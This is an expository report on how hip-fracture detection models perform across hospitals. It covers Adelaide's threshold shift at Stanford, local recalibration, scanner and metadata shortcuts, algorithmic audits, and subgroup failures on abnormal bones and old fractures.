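| Adelaide | 0.62 | 9 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 10 of 40 | 0 of 41 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford | 0.0001 | About 1 of 40 | 5 of 41 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The Stanford test included only 40 fractures, so the true sensitivity there could be from about 60% to 86%. That whole range is well below 95.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The lack of false alarms is less informative, because the true specificity could be as low as 91% with only 41 controls.

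The model's AUC at Stanford was 0.980 (95% confidence interval 0.931–1.000), not significantly different from its AUC in Adelaide (p = 0.20). Anyone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the model worked about as well at Stanford as in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the fall in sensitivity would make the model "clinically unusable" at Stanford unless someone reset the threshold. They knew of no earlier report of such behaviour in medical AI.

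### How ranking can survive a change in scores

The AUC can stay the same while sensitivity falls because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example below, moving the model to another hospital divides the odds for every score by ten. A score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.47 (odds of 0.9 to 1).

| Image | Score at the first hospital | Score at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
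| Fracture | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Fracture | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Fracture | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Control | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Control | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Control | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Control | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At each hospital, every fracture scores higher than every control, so the AUC is 1.0 at both. But a threshold of 0.62 detects all four fractures at the first hospital and only two of the four at the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 at the second hospital would detect all four without any false positives.

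Stanford showed a similar pattern, with more missed fractures and no false alarms. A general drop in scores could explain this, but so could much lower scores for about ten fractures, with the rest scoring as high as they would have in Adelaide. The AUC could stay high in either case. Stanford's 40 fractures and 41 controls form 1,640 pairs, and an AUC of 0.980 means that the model ranked about 33 of them wrongly. A single fracture image that scored below 33 of the controls would account for all of these errors. Comparing the controls' scores at the two hospitals would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a general drop would have lowered those scores as well.

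### The cost of a lower threshold

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had planned to look for a new threshold with a sensitivity above 95% if the model's sensitivity and specificity changed. They chose 0.0001, which detected about nine of the ten missed fractures and added five false positives.

The resulting loss of specificity would matter in an emergency department, although the paper attributes it to a minor reduction in the model's ability to rank images. Of the hips in the Adelaide emergency data, 14% had a fracture, so 1,000 hips would include 140 fractures. With its Adelaide error rates, the model would miss about 8 of them and raise about 8 false alarms. With its Stanford error rates, it would miss 35 and raise no false alarms at the old threshold, or miss about 4 and raise about 105 false alarms at the new one. The estimate of 105 is very uncertain because it is based on five false alarms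 among 41 controls, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 26%.

The result is also too favourable because the researchers chose the threshold on the same 81 images they used to measure its performance. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of pneumonia models for children, calls a threshold chosen on the test labels an "invalid oracle". Such thresholds raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 0.083 compared with thresholds chosen on separate validation images. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences between the validation and test images, so it does not directly measure how much the Stanford result overstates the model's performance.

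The threshold of 0.0001 also depends on very few images. Detecting 38 of the 40 fractures would give a sensitivity of exactly 95%, so exceeding 95% meant detecting 39. The threshold therefore had to be just below the second-lowest fracture score. Another sample of 40 fractures might have led to a threshold ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

A threshold this low also shows that the model's scores were not probabilities. About nine fractures and five controls at Stanford scored between 0.0001 and 0.62. A doctor who read a score of 0.01 as a 1% risk would be reassured, but most test images in that range had a fracture.

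### Possible causes of the change

A model's scores can differ between hospitals for several reasons. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term acquisition shift for the effects of different scanners or imaging protocols. In annotation shift, the hospitals would label the same image differently, and in manifestation shift, the disease itself looks different in each hospital's patients.

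A scanner effect is plausible but untested. The Adelaide records available to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not include scanner models or settings, so the researchers could not check whether the model gave lower scores to images from particular machines in Adelaide, or whether Stanford used machines that were absent from the training data.

The published figures make some other explanations less likely. The share of fracture images cannot explain the drop, because it was about half in both test sets and does not affect sensitivity. The fractures were also in similar places, with 45% in the neck of the femur in both sets. The average age was lower at Stanford (63.5) than in the Adelaide comparison set (74.3), but this probably does not explain the drop, because the model's sensitivity at the same threshold was 94.5% in a larger set of Adelaide emergency images with an average age of 63.7.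 Stanford might still have had more fractures with little displacement, which are harder to see.

Framing is another possible explanation. The Adelaide researchers cropped single hips from X-rays of the whole pelvis, but selected the Stanford images from X-rays of the hip. If the Stanford technicians centred the beam on one hip, the bone could have appeared at a slightly different angle or size.

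Errors could also occur when the images are cropped for the fracture network. In *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm*, a network that locates the hip joint kept a precision above 99% on frontal X-rays from an outside hospital, but its precision on side views fell from 98.5% to 84.0%. The Adelaide model uses only frontal views, so its cropping network may have worked well, but a poor crop could cut off part of a fracture.

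A metadata shortcut could also explain the Stanford results. The Adelaide results did not rule out that the model used traces of metadata to raise the scores of high-risk patients slightly. If those traces were missing or different at Stanford, the scores would have fallen without much change in their order, which would fit both the high AUC and the missed fractures. A scanner with lower contrast could have had the same effect, and the Stanford test does not show that metadata caused the failure.

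### Resetting the threshold with local images

The direct remedy is local recalibration, which changes the threshold for reporting a fracture but leaves the model unchanged. A hospital collects its own X-rays, establishes which patients had a fracture, runs the model on the images and chooses the threshold that gives the sensitivity it wants. It then checks that threshold on further local images.

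The main work in recalibrating a model for a new hospital is finding enough fractures. At Adelaide's rate of 14%, a hospital would need about 290 hip images to get 40 fractures, and at the 4% rate of Mount Sinai's emergency department it would need about 1,000. It would also have to follow up the patients, because the first report may have missed a fracture. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says such recalibration is rarely possible when a model moves between institutions, so it tests its own models at outside hospitals with the original thresholds.

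Hospitals may also want different thresholds. The tool in the Danish study by Bonde and colleagues caught nearly every fracture but raised many false alarms. That balance suits an aid for doctors, who can reject false alarms, but would be much less suitable for a system that orders CT scans by itself.

Recalibration works only if the model still ranks the new hospital's images well. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on each of three collections of eye photographs, and tested each network on the other two. The average AUC, which measures how well a model ranks images, fell from 0.913 on the network's own collection to 0.702 on the others.

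Rahman and colleagues then chose new thresholds using 10% of the images from each new collection (48 to 70 images). Specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell to 0.609, so balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. The scores of healthy and diseased eyes overlapped so much that a new threshold could do little except replace false positives with false negatives. The Adelaide model's scores for hips with and without fractures overlapped much less at Stanford, so it is a better candidate for recalibration than the glaucoma networks.

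### Realigning scores without labels

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, point out that a scanner replacement or a software update can cause the same problem inside one hospital. They note that harmful changes can occur even when a model's AUC holds up at the new site. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, corrects the scores without anyone needing to know which new patients have the disease.

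*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) explains that the method matches the cumulative distribution of the new scores to that of a reference set. As a simplified example, if 10% of the reference images score above 0.62, the method finds the score that 10% of the new images exceed and converts it to 0.62. It does the same at other points of the distribution and draws straight lines between them. The hospital can then keep the old threshold.

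This works if the two sets contain a similar share of fractures. Otherwise, the method corrects a real difference between the patients as if it were an error in the scores. For example, about 14% of images from the ordinary mix of Adelaide emergency patients scored above the 0.62 threshold. Aligning the Stanford scores with that mix would put about 11 of the 81 Stanford images above the threshold, so the model would miss at least 29 of the 40 fractures, compared with 10 without any correction. The 400 Adelaide comparison images would be a much better reference, because 48% of them scored above 0.62, which corresponds to about 39 Stanford images.

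Someone therefore has to know whether the scanners or the patients have changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes a way to detect a change in prevalence with the same alignment, but notes that this method would have to be used with others because it detects no other kind of change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) is a later attempt to identify such changes automatically.

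A single correction for a whole hospital cannot remove a shortcut, because it raises or lowers the scores without changing their order. The Mount Sinai model would still have an AUC of 0.52 on fully matched images. Separate corrections for each scanner can change the order of images from different scanners, and might weaken a scanner shortcut. But if one scanner is used for most emergency patients, these corrections would also remove a real difference in fracture rates from the scores.

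### A fixed threshold at three European hospitals

Sensitivity and specificity were more stable for the commercial device RBfracture, which was tested at three European hospitals on adults with a suspected fracture of a limb or the pelvis. Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) report that its operating point was fixed before the study and that it was not calibrated to local images. According to AuntMinnie, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.90 in Copenhagen, 0.91 in Berlin and 0.95 in Rotterdam.

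Broad training data may explain the stability. The developers used more than 320,000 X-rays from over 100 radiology departments on several continents, while the Adelaide model was trained on data from one hospital. But the two tests also differed in their patients, bones and models, so comparing them cannot show how much the training data mattered.

The study provides little evidence about hips. The protocol by Ruitenbeek and colleagues required a body region to have at least 20 fractures to be analyzed separately, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the hip and pelvis did not reach the minimum at all three hospitals. Overall sensitivity did not differ significantly between the hospitals, but sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two.

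In their protocol, the researchers planned to divide the results by body region and to analyze patients with several fractures separately. They did not plan to divide the results by scanner or to match patients on metadata. Each hospital's images also came from a period of about two months, which is too short to show whether the operating point would still be suitable after a machine was replaced. The researchers next plan to compare the device's performance before and after local calibration.

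### Newer hip studies with several hospitals

OccuNet, a model that detects femoral neck fractures, had a stronger test on hips. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes the study, which Nai-Feng Tian and colleagues published in *Radiology* in September 2026. The study included 2,576 patients from four hospitals who had a suspected hip injury and received both an X-ray and a CT or MRI scan. The researchers trained the model on 810 patients and tested it on 760 others in an internal test set and 1,006 in three external test sets.

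Across all 1,766 test patients, sensitivity was 97.5%, specificity was 98.8% and the AUC was 0.99. These figures combine the internal and external patients, so they could hide a drop at the outside hospitals, but not a large one. If fractures were equally common in all the test sets, sensitivity across the external sets was at least 95.6%, even if the model found every fracture in the internal set. Sensitivity in one of the three external sets could still have been as low as 87% if the three were the same size.

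OccuNet also detected 94.7% of 189 fractures that the first X-ray report had missed or left in doubt, compared with 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency physicians. CT or MRI had confirmed these fractures, so the labels did not depend on what a radiologist had noticed in the X-ray. Every patient had a suspected injury and a further scan, so the controls resembled the fracture patients more than outpatients with hip pain would have. This removes some differences in the patients' routes through the hospital, but AuntMinnie reports no matching on age, falls or other metadata, and no results by scanner.

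Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model*, found a large drop. Their model assigns fractures of the femoral neck to one of four grades, according to how far the bone has shifted. They developed it with X-rays and CT images of 529 patients from two Chinese hospitals and tested it on 277 patients from two others. Overall accuracy was 93% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and 79% at the outside hospitals. The mean AUC there was 0.75. For internal test patients, the AUCs in the results table average 0.90. (The text gives 0.96, which is close to the average for cross-validation.)

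At the outside hospitals, the model graded 85% of CT images correctly but only 75% of X-rays. X-rays made up a smaller share of the external test set (58%) than of the internal one (73%), so their greater difficulty does not explain the drop in performance. Han and colleagues divided the results by type of scan but not by scanner, and did not match patients on metadata. All their patients had a fracture, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would use a shortcut to decide whether a hip is broken. It does show that a hip model can become much worse at ranking images when it moves to another hospital, which choosing a new threshold would not fix.

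A test that uses several hospitals is not necessarily external. Yilmaz, Gem and colleagues (2025), in *An automated hip fracture detection, classification system on pelvic radiographs*, combined 1,657 X-rays from three Turkish hospitals and drew both training and test images from this set. They did not reserve a hospital for testing, report results by scanner or match on metadata. Their model could therefore have learned to recognise each hospital and used the hospitals' different fracture rates to predict fractures.

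| Hospital | Fracture | No fracture | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manisa Alaşehir State Hospital | 87 | 530 | 82 |
| Manisa City Hospital | 102 | 228 | 72 |
| Manisa Hafsa Sultan Hospital | 65 | 423 | 68 |

A program given only the hospital would separate fractures from images with neither a fracture nor an implant with an AUC of 0.61. The best networks of Yilmaz and colleagues scored above 0.99, although their task also included recognising implants, which is easier. The hospital alone cannot explain this result, but differences between hospitals, or between scanners or departments within each hospital, could still have raised the scores. Testing the networks at a fourth hospital would be a better check.

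### Shortcuts that hospitals share

Good performance at a new hospital is evidence that a model does not rely on a shortcut specific to the original hospital, such as the grain in images from one emergency department's scanner. The new hospital may have different scanners, or may use the same ones for different patients. But in Adelaide, California and Denmark, people who break a hip tend to be old and to have had a fall. A model that recognises signs of age or a fall could therefore perform well in all three places without detecting the fractures themselves.

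The three invented models below show the difference. The first detects visible breaks, so it flags 70% of fracture images and 10% of controls. The second detects only whether the patient has fallen, as 80% of fracture patients and 20% of controls have at both hospitals. The third can only distinguish the two scanners in the earlier example, one of which took 100 of the 110 fracture images. It cannot tell the new hospital's scanners apart.

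| What the model detects | AUC at the first hospital | AUC at the new hospital | AUC on matched images from the first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breaks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Signs of a fall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The first hospital's scanners | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Testing at another hospital exposes a model that relies on the scanner, but it cannot distinguish a model that detects fractures from one that detects falls. A test that matches patients with and without fractures on whether they fell distinguishes the two. Matching works only for variables in the records, though, while testing at a new hospital can expose a local shortcut that nobody thought to record.

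Hospitals also share some routines. Patients who cannot stand or be moved often have their X-ray taken with a portable machine, and two hospitals may buy those machines from the same manufacturer. Even a model that relies on the scanner could then still predict fractures well at the second hospital. Training on images from many hospitals has the same limit as testing on them. It makes the quirks of any one department less useful to the model, but age and falls predict fractures in nearly all departments, so the model can still rely on them.

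The Adelaide model's AUC of 0.980 at Stanford is well above the 0.79 that patient traits alone reached at Mount Sinai, so age and falls are unlikely to explain most of the model's performance. The comparison is imperfect because the Stanford researchers selected fractures and controls separately, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report only one average age for both groups combined. If the fracture patients were much older than the controls, age would have predicted fractures better at Stanford than at Mount Sinai.

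RBfracture draws a box around each suspected fracture. Van Der Zwart and colleagues counted a fracture as detected only if this box overlapped the one that experts had drawn. Knowing that a patient is 82 and has fallen does not reveal where a bone is broken, so a correctly placed box suggests that the device used the image. Metadata could still make the device more likely to draw a box, so this test does not rule out some use of a shortcut.

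A drop in performance at a new hospital is equally ambiguous, because it can come from a shortcut that no longer works, blurred images, harder fractures or different labelling. Han and colleagues' results from other hospitals do not distinguish between these causes.

Matching fracture patients and controls on metadata at the new hospital would combine the strengths of the two tests. A basic version would need no new images, because age is in nearly every patient's record and emergency notes usually mention a fall. Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner would require only the machine's name from the image header.

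## Audits and subgroup studies that found unexpected failures

Matched tests and tests at other hospitals measure a model's overall performance across all patients, which can be excellent even if the model fails on most patients with an uncommon condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such failures in the Adelaide model with an algorithmic audit, which is a structured search for the ways a model fails, whom each failure harms and how to prevent it. The model was wrong about three of the six hips with badly abnormal bones, and it missed one obvious fracture.

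### How the audit works

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *The medical algorithmic audit*, using the Adelaide audit as an example. They adapted the method from a framework by Raji and colleagues for auditing AI systems in any field. An inaccurate output counts as an error, and so does a correct output that the model clearly reached by a flawed process, because such a process is likely to cause errors later. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, such as missing fractures whenever the bone is deformed.

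The audit begins with scoping, when the auditor writes down the model's purpose and expected benefits. The Adelaide model is meant to detect hip fractures in the emergency department, so that the hospital can admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and book further scans if necessary. The expected benefits are faster admission and surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better health afterwards. The auditor also lists outcomes that must never happen.

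Next, the auditor maps the patient's path through the hospital before and after the model gives its result, and finds out how the X-rays reach the model and which kinds of patient or image are unusual. The auditor then turns this map into a list of risks using failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. For each step, the auditor asks what could go wrong and what would follow, and scores the answer.

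The Adelaide auditors scored each failure's severity from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and its frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors usually multiply such scores to rank failures. In a hypothetical audit, a missed fracture with a severity of 4 and a frequency of 2 would score 8, ranking above an unnecessary scan with a severity of 2 and a frequency of 3, which would score 6. Many audits also score how easily staff would notice each failure. The Adelaide auditors left this out because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to notice, so nearly all would have had the same score.

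The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. The result is only for deciding what to investigate first.

The auditor then collects the test images, the model's outputs, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data. The auditor can rarely access the model's code but usually doesn't need to, since submitting new images and reading the scores reveals most of the same things.

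Testing takes three forms. In subgroup testing, the auditor calculates performance separately for groups such as women, patients over 80 or patients with a particular type of fracture. In error review, an expert checks every false alarm and missed case for shared features and compares these errors with cases the model got right. If a pattern appears, the expert labels every image that fits it, including those the model classified correctly, so that the error rate for that pattern can be calculated. In adversarial testing, the auditor changes the images to see what makes the model fail. DeGrave and colleagues used this approach to show that side markers and the position of the shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

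Finally, the auditor decides what to do about the failures. Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the difficult cases, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital cannot change the model, but it can require a doctor to check the results, use a different pathway for certain patients or stop using the model. It can also set in advance a minimum performance below which it will switch the model off.

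Liu and colleagues do not specify who should carry out the audit. Oakden-Rayner, the auditor in Adelaide, had also corrected the training labels. Someone so familiar with the data may spot problems that an outsider would miss, but may also share the developers' assumptions.

### The Adelaide model against 13 clinicians

Before the audit, 13 clinicians read the same 400 Adelaide images that the team used for comparison with Stanford. Five radiologists used the high-quality monitors that Australian standards require for diagnosis. Three other radiologists and five doctors from other specialties used the ordinary monitors found in emergency departments and wards.

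| Reader | AUC |
|---|---|
| Adelaide model | 0.994 |
| Five radiologists, diagnostic monitors | 0.969 |
| Three radiologists, ordinary monitors | 0.943 |
| Five other doctors, ordinary monitors | 0.902 |

The model also did better than every doctor on sensitivity (95.5%, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist) and specificity (99.5%, compared with at most 97.5%).

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted hesitant answers. Each doctor chose between "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" and "no fracture", and both "likely" answers included a request for further imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as a detection, because the researchers wanted to know how often the model could spare patients another scan. When they also counted "likely fracture", the AUC of the five radiologists rose to 0.985, and its confidence interval (0.958 to 1.000)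 included the model's score. This weakens the evidence that the model was better at noticing fractures, although it was better at giving a definite answer.

The radiologists also worked without the referral notes. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), which includes an earlier version of the paper, explains that the experiment was meant to test how well they read images, not how well they diagnose patients.

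### Results by age, sex and type of fracture

The first subgroup results were reassuring. The model's AUC was 0.996 for men and 0.994 for women. It was lowest for patients over 80, at 0.988, but the radiologists' AUC for that group, 0.967, was also slightly below their average. The team could not check for differences by race or ethnicity because the Adelaide records did not include either.

A radiologist also labelled each fracture by location and by how far the broken pieces had moved apart. The table shows the groups with the most and least displacement and two less common locations.

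| Type of fracture | Cases | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe displacement | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Subtle, with little or no displacement | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the femur) | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Subtrochanteric (below the bony prominences of the upper femur) | 6 | 0.970 | 0.968 |

The model scored below the radiologists only on subtle fractures, and there were just nine of them. The team concluded that none of these results looked clearly abnormal.

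An earlier study of the same model, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), found larger differences. It used 643 Adelaide fractures and reported sensitivity instead of AUC. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

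The paper calls this hidden stratification, meaning that a good overall score conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. The model missed 8.9% of cervical fractures, compared with 1.9% of all fractures. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total, so these percentages imply that they accounted for more than half of the missed fractures. Missing them matters for treatment because a cervical fracture, a break through the neck of the femur, can cut off the blood supply to the ball of the joint.

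The later study may have looked more reassuring because of the measure it used. Its AUC was 0.984 for cervical fractures and 0.994 overall, but a model with a high AUC can still miss fractures at the chosen threshold, as happened at Stanford. Subgroup results should therefore include sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use.

The 2019 study found a similar problem in a large public collection of arm and shoulder X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Only about 60% of the worn joints were labelled "abnormal", probably because radiologists often don't mention minor wear. The lower AUC therefore came at least partly from the labels.

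### The ten errors

The Adelaide model made ten errors on the 400 images, an error rate of 2.5%. The published paper describes them as "nine false negatives and one false negative", but the last error must be a false positive, because a specificity of 99.5% means one false alarm among 200 hips without a fracture.

Oakden-Rayner looked through the errors and found abnormal bones and joints more often than expected. A search of all 400 images found six similar hips. Some had Paget's disease, in which bone breaks down and regrows too quickly, leaving its fine internal struts coarse and disorganised. Others had a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint.

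The model was wrong about three of the six hips (50%), compared with seven of the other 394 (1.8%). The images published by Liu and colleagues show that, among the six, it missed two of the three fractures and raised a false alarm on one of the three hips without a fracture. That was its only false alarm in the whole test.

These three errors lowered the model's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they were not apparent from the main results. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said the risks were "only detected via audit".

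The proposed response was to monitor false alarms in patients with deformed hips and to exclude such patients from the model's intended use if further cases confirmed a failure mode. The two missed fractures seem a stronger reason for exclusion, because a false alarm usually leads to another scan, while a patient with a missed fracture may be sent home. To exclude these patients, someone would have to recognise the deformity before the model gave its result. The Adelaide system already has a network that filters out hips with metal implants, and a similar one for deformed bones might work if the team could find enough examples to train it.

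One of the remaining errors, and the most surprising in the study, was a missed fracture whose pieces had moved far apart, which a doctor would normally find easy to see. Yet the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the researchers compared each group with all 200 controls, an AUC that rounds to 1.000 means this fracture scored higher than at least 192 of them. Its score was apparently high relative to the controls but below the threshold of 0.62, so the AUC did not reveal the error.

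Other fracture models make such errors too. *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* shows a badly displaced collarbone fracture that an AI tool missed, although 11 of 15 readers had found it without the tool. The tool detected every hip and pelvic fracture in that study.

According to Liu and colleagues, 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. For example, a reader may search only part of the image or stop looking after finding one abnormality. A model processes the whole image every time, so there is no reason to expect it to fail in the same places. This can make it a useful second reader, but a doctor's sense of which cases are easy is then a poor guide to where the model is safe. The thesis describes the Adelaide model as more "brittle" than a human for this reason.

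### What the heat maps highlighted

The auditor also examined heat maps made with Grad-CAM. This method weights each pattern map from the CNN's last layers by how much the fracture score would rise if that pattern were slightly stronger. It then adds the weighted maps together and lays the result over the X-ray as bright and dark areas.

In the Adelaide images, the maps' bright areas tended to lie along the inner edge of the neck of the femur. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that continues along the underside of the pubic bone. Radiologists check this curve because a break in it can indicate a fracture. But the maps almost never highlighted the outer edge of the neck, even when the bone there was clearly broken and the model had correctly detected the fracture.

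This may explain why the model missed the displaced fracture. The bone's outer edge was plainly broken, but the displaced pieces happened to line up so that the inner curve looked intact. A model that relied mainly on the inner curve could have classified the hip as healthy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that little can be concluded from a single case.

Heat maps are weak evidence, partly because they show where a contribution came from but not what the network detected there. A model that recognised a scanner from the grain of the image over the femoral neck could produce the same map as one that recognised a crack. A dark area also does not prove that the model does not use that part of the bone. If a break in the inner curve is enough to produce a high score, the outer edge may add little in most images but still matter in others.

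In a thesis chapter written with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, Oakden-Rayner argues that these maps cannot show whether any individual decision is right, although a map that matches a radiologist's habits can lead people to assume that the model reasons in the same way. The maps are more useful when many are examined together, which is how a skin cancer model was found to be concentrating on ink marks that surgeons had drawn on the skin. By this standard, the general lack of attention to the outer edge is worth investigating, but the explanation of the one missed fracture is only a guess.

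Researchers could directly test whether the model depends on the inner curve by digitally repairing that curve in X-rays of broken hips and leaving the outer edge broken. A sharp fall in the scores would show that it does. The paper reports no such experiment.

### What six cases can show

Six abnormal hips are far too few to estimate how often the model fails on such cases. It made errors on three of the six, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88% for its error rate.

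Chance alone is unlikely to explain the cluster. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 images, the probability of at least three landing in a given group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. But this figure overstates the evidence, because the auditor chose the group after seeing the errors. Hips differ in many ways, so someone who looks for a common feature among ten images will often find one. For the same reason, the group's 50% error rate is probably an overestimate.

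Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply to this objection that their audit was meant to find possible sources of harm, not to measure how often each one occurs. Liu and colleagues likewise say that any suspicious subgroup needs a further study with enough cases. The reply is partly convincing, because a hospital that learns of three errors in six patients with deformed bones has good reason to check such patients' X-rays by hand, even if the true error rate turns out to be 15%.

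An audit can reveal a hazard with a handful of cases, but it needs many more to rule one out. If the model had made no errors on the six abnormal hips, the true error rate could still have been as high as 46%. The good results for small groups, such as the six subtrochanteric fractures, are therefore much less informative than the bad result for abnormal bones.

The Adelaide team could have narrowed the uncertainty with images it already had. The 400 hips came from a set of 4,577 images of emergency patients. If abnormal bones were as common in the full set, a radiologist would find about 69, enough to estimate an error rate near 50% to within about 12 percentage points. Someone would have to look at every image to find them, which would take time.

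### Old fractures in a Danish study

A larger study of a commercial tool used subgroups chosen in advance. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) included 642 consecutive patients, with a median age of 82, who had hip or pelvic X-rays at several Danish hospitals after an injury. Radiology reports, informed by CT and MRI scans where available, served as the correct answers. The tool's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 86%.

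Among patients with an old fracture but no new one, specificity was only 29% (confidence interval 13% to 51%), so the tool raised a false alarm in about seven out of ten. The interval is consistent with 7 correct results among 24 patients. If those counts are right, these patients made up only about 6% of the 380 without a new fracture but about a third of the false alarms. This finding is firmer than the one about abnormal bones in Adelaide, because the researchers had planned in advance to examine this group and even the top of the interval is far below the overall specificity.

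Sensitivity also varied with the site of the fracture. It was 95% for the neck of the femur and 92% for the trochanteric region just below it, but 82% for the pelvis and 58% for the acetabulum, the socket of the hip joint. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 28% to 85%. A hospital that used the tool only to find broken hips would get a higher sensitivity than the overall 87%, but a negative result would not rule out a pelvic fracture.

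A healed fracture can leave a bump, a bend or a dense line in the bone, and a single X-ray may not show how old the fracture is. A doctor can look at earlier images or ask the patient. Information from the patient's record would correct a model that mistakes an old fracture for a new one, so withholding all such information does not always help.

In *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses*, Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the errors RBfracture made on 2,054 X-rays, mostly of limbs other than the hip, at an English hospital. Of the 54 missed fractures, 50 were subtle or barely displaced. Of the 58 false alarms, 53 involved growth plates, worn joints or artificial joints, and four involved old or healed fractures.

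This does not show that RBfracture handles old fractures better than the tool in the Danish study, because Al Hajaj and colleagues counted the causes of errors but did not report how many patients had an old fracture. Four false alarms would be a very poor result among five such patients but a good one among 200. This is why Liu and colleagues tell auditors to label the correctly classified images as well.

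Al Hajaj and colleagues also tracked the patients' outcomes, which are relevant to the severity scores in an audit. Of the patients with a missed fracture, 61% needed follow-up at a fracture clinic and three needed hospital admission. False alarms also had consequences, including eight extra scans and six admissions.

### Audit steps that could have exposed the Mount Sinai problem

The failures in Adelaide and Denmark involved unusual anatomy and rare cases rather than metadata. Paget's disease and healed fractures change the bone itself, whichever machine takes the X-ray. According to the thesis, the audit team had no reasonable explanation for the threshold shift at Stanford. Matched tests would not have revealed the errors on abnormal bones, since the Adelaide model's AUC stayed at 0.99 on matched controls.

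Under Liu and colleagues' definition, many of the Mount Sinai model's correct answers would count as errors, because the model reached them by a flawed process that depended on metadata. But an auditor would first have to discover that dependence, and it is unclear whether an audit would have caught it.

A good first step at Mount Sinai would have been to draw a causal diagram, as Liu and colleagues recommend, with arrows from each cause to its effects. One arrow would run from the fracture to the image. Another path would run from the fracture to the doctor's suspicion, then to the department, the scanner and the image. The diagram would show that a model could use the scanner to predict fractures, but not that it did.

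The auditor would then need records of hospital process factors, which Liu and colleagues list among the labels to collect, and of the scanner, which they name as a variable for subgroup tests. Without these labels, an audit would probably have missed the problem, because tests by age and sex alone would have looked sound, just as matching on those two variables did. The Adelaide audit had no scanner labels, so it could not have detected a similar dependence on the scanner.

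With scanner labels, a simple subgroup test can be very revealing. In the earlier two-scanner example, a model that recognises only the scanner, and classifies everything from A as a fracture, would give these results:

| Scanner | Fractures detected | Controls cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 0.50 |
| Both | 100 of 110 | 990 of 1,890 | 0.72 |

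The overall AUC of 0.72 comes entirely from the difference between the scanners. Within each one, the model is guessing.

The Mount Sinai data would have given a less clear result. The test set had 207 fracture images from up to twelve scanners, an average of at least 17 per scanner, so the separate AUCs would have been uncertain. The model could also have used traces of age, falls or the department to rank images from the same scanner. Splitting the images by one variable does not control for the others, and splitting by every variable at once would leave almost no images in each group. Matching on many variables together avoids this problem, but Liu and colleagues do not include it among their tests.

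Error review works best when the shortcut is visible. In the 2019 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist reviewed cases of collapsed lung that a chest X-ray model had missed. Many of them had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had partly learned to detect the drain. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had one. The AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for those without a drain, who were the patients in danger.

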